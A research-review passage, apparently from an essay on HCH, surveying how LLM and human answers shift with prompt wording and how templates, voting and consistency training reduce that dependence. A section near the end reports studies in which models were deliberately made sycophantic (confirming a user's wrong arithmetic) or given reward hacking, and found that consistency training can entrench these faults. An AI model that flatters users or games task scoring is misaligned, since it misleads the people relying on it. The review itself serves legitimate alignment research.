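Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions based on opinion surveys. In some pairs, the questions differed by a change known to shift people's answers, such as reversing the options or beginning with "Wouldn't you agree". In others, they differed by typos or scrambled letters inside words, which don't affect people's answers. A model that responds like a person should react only to the first kind of change.

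No model matched the human pattern on all five survey biases, and every model reacted to some of the typos and scrambled letters. RLHF, a form of training that rewards responses people prefer, made models less like people in both respects. The RLHF models reacted less to the survey biases than their base models did, but usually more to the misspellings.

This is good evidence that sensitivity to wording isn't a single trait that people and models have in different amounts. But it's less direct than it looks, because Tjuatja and colleagues compared the models with trends from earlier research and didn't test the new pairs on people. The models, from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families, are also old.

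In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to between 285 and 491 people in each of three studies. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The models tended to answer "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?"

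People didn't show this bias towards "no". Like the models, they preferred doing nothing over acting, but less strongly. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), wording also had some influence on people's answers, though far less than on the models'. A yes-or-no node could therefore have a serious fault that a person in its place wouldn't.

Newer models still have this kind of fault, but it affects the form of the answer more than the underlying judgment. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models in 23 configurations on 20 dilemmas and found some bias from the answer format in every configuration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias towards "no" of 0.91 out of a possible 1, of which 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from its place as the last option. However, the models' numerical ratings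 of each course of action stayed fairly stable across 24 ways of asking, and their free-text answers largely agreed with those ratings.

Prompt format can also distort comparisons between models and people. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgments. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgments don't hold up.

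In some tests, people respond more like the models that are least sensitive to the prompt. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between gambles. Models trained for mathematical reasoning barely reacted to the order of the options or to whether the choice involved gains or losses. Conversational models reacted strongly to both, and people were closer to the reasoning models.

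The result for order is easier to interpret than the result for framing, because the formula for the framing score suggests that the loss version turned prizes into losses, which would change the question and not just its wording. The human figures also describe the whole group, so opposite changes by individuals could have cancelled out.

The reasoning models reacted to wording as little as people do, but they still didn't choose as people do. Their choices had a correlation of 0.86 or more with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff, compared with 0.14 for people's choices. Among the seven leading models in the main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, a conversational model, was closest to people, with a correlation of 0.42.

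### Whether information and arguments correct people

People in HCH can get help before they answer, so their first reaction to a question matters less than what they conclude after consulting others. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested something slightly similar in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. Before choosing between a safe option and a gamble, a model could read up to four cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case, much as a node reads its subanswers.

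Without cards, all six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the question described losses. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap shrank from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66. Even the reductions are hard to interpret, because most of the cards counted against the gamble and could have pushed a model towards the safe option under either wording.

The experiment also included 198 students, who chose how many cards to open. When they opened at most one, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. That would be encouraging for HCH if opening more cards had removed the difference, but the students always saw the gain scenarios first, the loss scenarios had different topics, and students who open more cards may be more careful.

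Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, give a reason for caution. They studied people checking answers from GPT-4, which the participants knew was usually right. In one study, some participants read arguments for both possible answers before talking to the model. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the other, participants researched the model's answers online, half of them with guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

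Neither study varied the wording, and an hour of online research is far less than unlimited help. But Christiano's optimism about considered judgment depends on people scrutinising their own conclusions, and when these participants checked theirs, they sometimes reinforced a mistake. Someone in HCH who reads a copy's answer before thinking about the question could make the same error.

Carro and colleagues used a debate experiment to test whether arguments can overcome what people already believe. About half of their 507 participants began with a correct general belief about the technology under discussion and half with a mistaken one. In the main condition, each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Models did the same without any assigned belief.

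| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically reliable. People gained the most of these judges, but they also had the most room to improve, since many of the facts were probably in the models' training data. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell but was still much higher than people's improved accuracy.

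The human result is also less secure than the 16-point gain suggests. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly at first and 53 afterwards. Because the group began below 50%, answering at random the second time would also have tended to raise its accuracy, and 92 people tossing coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. A separate group's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading debates, which makes a real benefit more likely, although that gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

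Groups of people did best when they voted after the debate and gave confident members more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Further discussion afterwards added nothing. For panels of models, no voting method produced a significant gain, and forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The exception was discussion among seven judges drawn from different models, which raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the gain.

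HCH consists of copies of one person, so in this respect it is more like the panel of identical models than like a group of different people, and the gain from voting among people may not carry over to it. The experiment tested whether judges correct their prior beliefs, not how they respond to wording. But the same debates helped some judges and hurt others, so it is risky to predict how people will judge from how a model judges.

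### If the model imitates a person

Suppose that a model stands in for Hugh by predicting what he would say, as H′ does in amplification. Let h(w) be the probability that Hugh says "yes" to wording w, m(w) the probability that the model does, and e(w) = m(w) − h(w) the model's error. For two wordings w and w′,

m(w) − m(w′) = [h(w) − h(w′)] + [e(w) − e(w′)].

The first bracket is Hugh's own sensitivity, and only this part counts against HCH. The second comes from imperfect imitation. If Hugh says "yes" to one wording 70% of the time and to the other 50%, and the model says it 90% and 40%, the model shifts by 50 points, 20 from Hugh's sensitivity and 30 from imperfect imitation.

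The first bracket should be close to zero for a typo or an extra space, so nearly all of the model's shift is imitation error. The bracket could be large for a change from "saved" to "die", and the only way to measure it is to ask Hugh, or people like him, both versions. A developer who has only the model's answers can't tell how much of the shift comes from each part.

A model that gives the same answer under every wording can also fail as an imitation. If rewording a question shifts Hugh's answer by 20 points and the model's stays the same, the model is wrong about him for at least one wording. Its steadiness may make it a better adviser, but its answers no longer show what Hugh would say.

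Part of the imitation error seems to come from how companies train chatbots. In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of the same model with and without such training. Dolan reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 was biased towards "no", but the version before chatbot training wasn't, and neither was Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This fits the finding that RLHF made the Llama 2 models less like people. The comparison covers only one family of models, and lacking one bias doesn't mean Centaur imitates people well. Still, the result suggests that an imitator trained on people's answers could avoid some of the faults of an off-the-shelf chatbot.

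Asking a chatbot to play a person is a weaker substitute. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect until the prompt named the classic effect, and adding a persona could then reverse the effect. People can show the effect without knowing its name. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to judge debates as someone with a mistaken belief. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in this role from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The two models can't both have imitated the same kind of person well. The instructions, which were to answer from the assigned perspective but revise it for strong enough reasons, may have contributed to the difference.

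### If the model uses its own judgment

If nodes prompt a model for its own best answer, the model's flip rate isn't direct evidence of Hugh's. Hugh might be swayed by the order of the options even if a reasoning model isn't, so a tree built from such models could be steadier than HCH.

The arithmetic of how flips spread does carry over to human trees, because it doesn't depend on what kind of node produces the flips. Shared flips carry over too, because every node in HCH is the same person, Hugh. A phrase that misleads one copy of him will probably mislead the others who read it, so a vote among copies who all read the same words would mostly repeat his first reaction.

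The difference is in how often a node's answer changes, which depends on what people do with the time and help that HCH gives them. Hugh can ask what "saved" means, compare two versions of a question, or have a copy look for loaded words. The experiments on people mostly measured quick answers from someone working alone, so they probably overstate how often a careful person in HCH would change an answer. How much they overstate it is unknown, because none of these studies gave people several days, reliable helpers and the same question in two wordings.

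## Ways to make a tree depend less on wording

A developer who finds that a tree's answer depends on wording would probably first restrict how the nodes phrase their subquestions, since that is the easiest remedy. If that isn't enough, the developer can ask each question several times and combine the answers, or train the model to answer more consistently.

### Fixed templates for subquestions

A node in the transit tree could pick a question form from a list, such as "Which has the lower total cost over 30 years, __ or __?", and fill in the blanks. Two branches that need the same comparison would then send exactly the same text if they picked the same form and filled it in the same way. This adds almost no work, and it can save calls because a program can store the first answer and reuse it. But the node still chooses the form and what goes in the blanks, so the question might be about total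 cost in one run and construction cost in another.

The developer also has to choose the wording of each form, and a bad choice affects every node that uses it. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, had GPT-4o mini label 500 questions by the type of answer each called for, such as a number or a location. Liu wrote 20 instructions with the same meaning. With the best one, which began "Examine the meaning of the question", the model gave the right label 80.8% of the time. With the worst, which asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect, it was right 54.6% of the time, a difference few designers could have predicted by reading the two instructions.

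Testing the candidates first helps, but there may be no template that suits every question. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured this with the fraction

1 − (gap between the best and worst templates' average scores) / (average gap between the best and worst template on a single example).

The gap between the best and worst templates can be measured on each example and then averaged, or measured between the templates' overall averages. The two gaps would be equal if the same template were best on every example and the same one worst. Sadrieh found that the second gap was on average 54% smaller than the first across four models and 11 datasets, as it would be if the gaps were 50 and 23 points. More than half of the variation therefore came from templates that suited some examples and not others, and choosing the best template overall can't remove it. Two small models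 also shared a best template on only about 30% of datasets, so a developer who changes the model has to choose again.

### Swapping the order of options

A template that compares two designs has to mention one of them first. The remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. Let p be the probability that a judge gives to the first design when the prompt mentions it first, and p′ the probability it gives to the same design when the prompt mentions it second. The averaged probability is

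(p + p′)/2.

If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever design comes first, then p is 0.9, p′ is 0.1 and the average is 0.5, which correctly shows no preference.

Lukassen and colleagues recommend this second call for typed decision models, all of which had a position bias in their tests. It doubles the cost, but two calls to these models still cost about an eighteenth as much as one call to a typical 2026 language model. None of the 2026 language models had a position bias by the same test, so a second call to them gains little.

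When a judge returns only a verdict, its two verdicts may conflict. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), this happened on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. A common rule is to count these conflicts as ties. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this rule lowered every judge's score by 3 to 13 points on LLMBar, a benchmark with deliberately misleading pairs, because it discarded correct verdicts. In a tree, it would be better to investigate the question further when the verdicts conflict.

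A developer can also shuffle the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores, then average a model judge's ratings across several orders. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), averaging over about three random orders achieved most of the possible gain in agreement with human ratings, so a developer doesn't need to try all 120 orders of a five-point scale.

Averaging over orders corrects only for order. A judge that marks down emotional answers will do so whichever answer comes first.

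### Voting over paraphrases

To reduce the effect of phrasing itself, a developer can send several paraphrases of a question and have a program take the majority answer. Suppose that each of five paraphrases departs from a node's usual answer 20% of the time. If they depart independently, the chance that at least three do so is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

If the paraphrases all depart on the same questions, the majority answer also departs 20% of the time, so the extra calls don't help. The same is true if the paraphrases split evenly on 40% of questions and always agree on the rest.

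In Liu's experiment, GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different instructions 71% of the time on average. Two majority votes agreed nearly 90% of the time when each used five instructions, and 95% when each used ten. Accuracy also rose by about 9% with ten instructions. Agreement would have been higher, at least 92% and 98%, if every instruction had departed from the usual label independently and equally often on every question. Even the measured agreement between votes may be too high, because Liu had only 20 instructions, and votes that shared some of them would agree more often.

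*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority verdict can't change if more than half of the voters each keep that verdict under every allowed change. This condition is demanding because it requires most of the voters to be stable already.

Voting can also discard a correct answer. Faghih and colleagues found that models often answered correctly under at least one paraphrase, but a majority vote keeps that answer only if it is common enough. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) proposes giving more weight to answers that stay the same when the prompt is reworded, especially when the new wording is very different. This weighting beat plain majority voting by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points on reasoning tasks.

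Where the votes take place matters more. In the earlier example, the root says "yes" only if all nine leaves do, and each leaf flips independently 5% of the time. Without voting, a "yes" at the root changes 37% of the time. Running the whole tree five times and taking a majority at the end lowers this to 27%. Asking each leaf question five ways and voting on each leaf lowers it to 1% with about the same number of calls, because the votes correct most flips before they can combine.

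Voting on individual subquestions leaves the decomposition fixed. To cover changes in decomposition at every level, each paraphrase would need its own subtree, which greatly increases the number of calls. A tree with four levels, in which every node above the leaves has three subquestions, takes 40 calls. Voting with five paraphrases on fixed subquestions raises that to 200. If each paraphrase grows its own subtree, the number of calls rises by a factor of 5 at the root, 25 at the second level, 125 at the third and 625 at the leaves, for a total of 18,080. A developer could reasonably limit this treatment to the root, where a change in decomposition affects the most nodes.

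### Comparing the remedies on the same tasks

Most researchers test a remedy on their own choice of models and tasks, which makes the results hard to compare. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested several remedies on eight open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, using 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They changed the layout of each prompt but not its wording, and for each task they measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten layouts.

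The most successful method was Batch Calibration, which reduced the spread significantly on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them. It corrects a model's general preference for some answers by computing

log p(y | x) − (average of log p(y | x′) over a batch of questions x′)

for each possible answer y to a question x, and choosing the answer with the highest result. This takes almost no extra computing, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

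Batch Calibration also assumes that the answers are fairly evenly balanced. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct 90% of the time, it degraded more than any other method. That is a serious problem for a tree that checks whether a design meets all of its requirements. If the design does meet them, every leaf should be "yes", but the correction would push the less confident leaves towards "no", and one "no" is enough to change the root's answer.

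Averaging the model's probabilities over several layouts reduced the spread on four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad layout could distort the average. Fine-tuning on varied layouts raised accuracy a lot but reduced the spread on only one model. Penalizing inconsistent answers during that training made both accuracy and spread worse.

Seleznyov and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks. Even without voting, the accuracy of these models varied much less between layouts, with average spreads of 3.2 and 4.5 percentage points, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Majority voting over layouts reduced these spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points and left accuracy almost unchanged. It may have worked better than averaging because a bad layout gets only one vote, however confident the model is. The spreads measure differences in overall accuracy, so individual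 answers may have changed more often than the small spreads suggest.

How a program reads the answer also made a large difference. With Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across layouts averaged 16 points when the model wrote its answer and 1.5 when the program picked the most probable option. Hua and colleagues found written answers steadier, but they had another model mark the answers, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match. If a tree passes written answers to a program, the program should therefore accept a correct answer in more than one form.

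### Training for consistent answers

With voting, the developer pays for several model calls on every question. Training costs more at first, but afterwards each node needs only one call. Training also requires changing the model's weights, which users of commercial models often can't do.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on its own majority answers, so nobody has to supply correct ones. The model answers each question under 4 to 15 prompt variations. If more than half of the answers agree, that answer becomes the training target for every variation; otherwise the method skips the question. Training also moves the model's probabilities under prompts that produced minority answers towards those under the prompts that produced the most confident majority answers. Across 11 datasets, agreement between prompts rose by an average of 11.6 percentage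 points, and F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9. In tests on datasets other than the one used for training, agreement rose in 64 of 80 cases.

Sadrieh's method trains on correct answers but changes how the model learns from different templates. Each template produces its own gradient, which here means a list of adjustments to the model's weights. On Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the weights, and ordinary averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' size. Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES method deals with this in three steps:

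- For each template, drop the smallest 20% of the adjustments.
- For each weight, add up the remaining adjustments to find the dominant direction.
- Average only the adjustments in that direction.

If three templates produce adjustments of +3, +2 and −1 for a weight, ordinary averaging gives 1.33 and Prompt-TIES gives 2.5. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops adjustments at random instead of by size.

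Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of task. The main measure was the variance in a model's score on the same example across templates, excluding examples the model never solved. On the two smallest models, both methods roughly halved this variance, to about 0.06 at best. If every answer were either right or wrong, a variance of 0.06 would mean that two random templates gave different results about 12% of the time, so a good deal of sensitivity remained.

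The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters, although these varied much less to begin with. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, which uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights. That may be right, but only the larger models used LoRA, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from the effect of size.

Sadrieh also tested a penalty for differences between the model's outputs under different templates. On the Llama models, the penalty made outputs more consistent on the training tasks but not on new ones. This contrasts with Hejabi and colleagues' results on new datasets, though Sadrieh didn't test their method. One form of consistency training therefore won't necessarily work because another did. For models that judge whether text is safe, *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training made scores much more similar across paraphrases.

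### A consistent answer can be consistently wrong

The main objection to these remedies is that a template or a set of paraphrases is itself a choice of framing. In the disease problem, a template that always counts the people saved could lead every node to choose the certain programme, while one that always counts deaths could lead every node to choose the gamble. Either tree would look stable. Voting over five paraphrases wouldn't help if all five counted the people saved.

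Sadrieh found a small example when comparing two trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B on six difficult questions. The version with ordinary training split its answers roughly evenly between templates. The version trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template on four of the six questions, but on one of those four it was wrong every time. A parent node would then have lacked the disagreement that might have revealed the mistake.

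Liu calls this problem "stubborn consistency" and warns that voting can reinforce it. Liu's own example is less convincing, because the models in it were often wrong without being very consistent. Two models rated the truthfulness of political claims on a six-point scale and chose the right rating only about 30% of the time, but pairs of instructions also led to different ratings on 29% to 54% of the claims.

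Africa and Mani (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They deliberately gave models faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One fault was sycophancy, agreeing with users who are wrong. For example, if a user said that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, the model would confirm it, although the answer is 6. Another fault was reward hacking, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

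One method trains a model to answer a prompt that contains a misleading cue as it would answer the same prompt without the cue. This reduced reward hacking by an average of 48.5 percentage points. Average sycophancy rose by 10 points, though not reliably. A related method that matches the model's internal states reduced reward hacking by 55.2 points and reliably raised sycophancy by 18.8 points.

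Earlier work, including *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), used the same two methods to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain that those models usually gave honest answers to prompts without a cue, so the training spread good behaviour. Their own models had deliberately been made sycophantic beforehand, so the training often copied that fault. Such models may not be typical, but the explanation applies to any method that uses a model's own answers as the target. Africa and Mani recommend fixing such faults before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

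The best reply to the objection is that a declared choice of wording can be inspected and tested. Liu compares a prompt to a weighing scale that needs calibration. When nodes phrase questions freely, their framings are scattered over thousands of subquestions that nobody reads. With a template, a critic can point out that "saved" is a loaded word and suggest an alternative, and the developer can run the tree with both wordings. If the verdict changes, the developer can report both results.

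This is a good defence of templates and lists of paraphrases, as long as people with different views can suggest wordings. Liu acknowledges that all 20 instructions came from one person and reflect that person's habits. The defence is weaker for consistency training, because a developer can inspect the training prompts but can't read a framing from the finished model's weights. When a question has no answer key, such as "Which design is better?", testing can show that the framing matters but not which framing is right.

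### Keeping the sensitivity that a node needs

Consistency training could also teach a model to ignore differences that should change its answer. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of such training. A rule checks whether two prompts are related, for example as paraphrases, and whether their answers are related as they should be. The model scores 0 for a consistent pair of answers and −1 for an inconsistent one.

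Suppose that 5 in 100 pairs of questions treated as paraphrases differ in meaning and have different correct answers. "Which design is cheaper?" and "Which design is cheaper to build?" could be such a pair. A model that answers everything correctly would score −0.05 on average, while a model that ignores the difference would score a perfect 0, so the training would favor the less accurate model.

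A model could also get a perfect consistency score by giving the same vague answer to everything. Pres and colleagues therefore suggest combining the score with ordinary training that rewards helpful, specific answers. They acknowledge that consistency training may still cause "harmful rigidity" where an answer should depend on context, and that researchers don't yet know when this happens.

Models already overlook some important changes, as Ismailov and Asanova found when they swapped words such as "max" and "min". They also replaced ordinary words with technical ones. One problem asked for the number of segments of non-space "characters" in a text. When they changed "characters" to "phonemes", the sounds of speech, all six models still wrote code that split the text at spaces. Ismailov and Asanova recommend training that rewards a model for ignoring harmless changes and for responding to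 meaningful ones.

The training set for a tree could pair each question with a paraphrase that should get the same answer and a near-copy that should get a different one, such as a question about the highest cost instead of the lowest. Sadrieh tested a method with a similar aim, called CoIN, which is meant to make a model's internal states more alike for rewordings of one example and less alike for different examples. It had this effect when the prompt included its answer, but much less with the prompt alone. Overall, it did no better than mixing several templates into ordinary training. Whichever method the developer chooses, the test afterwards should include near-copies as well as paraphrases.
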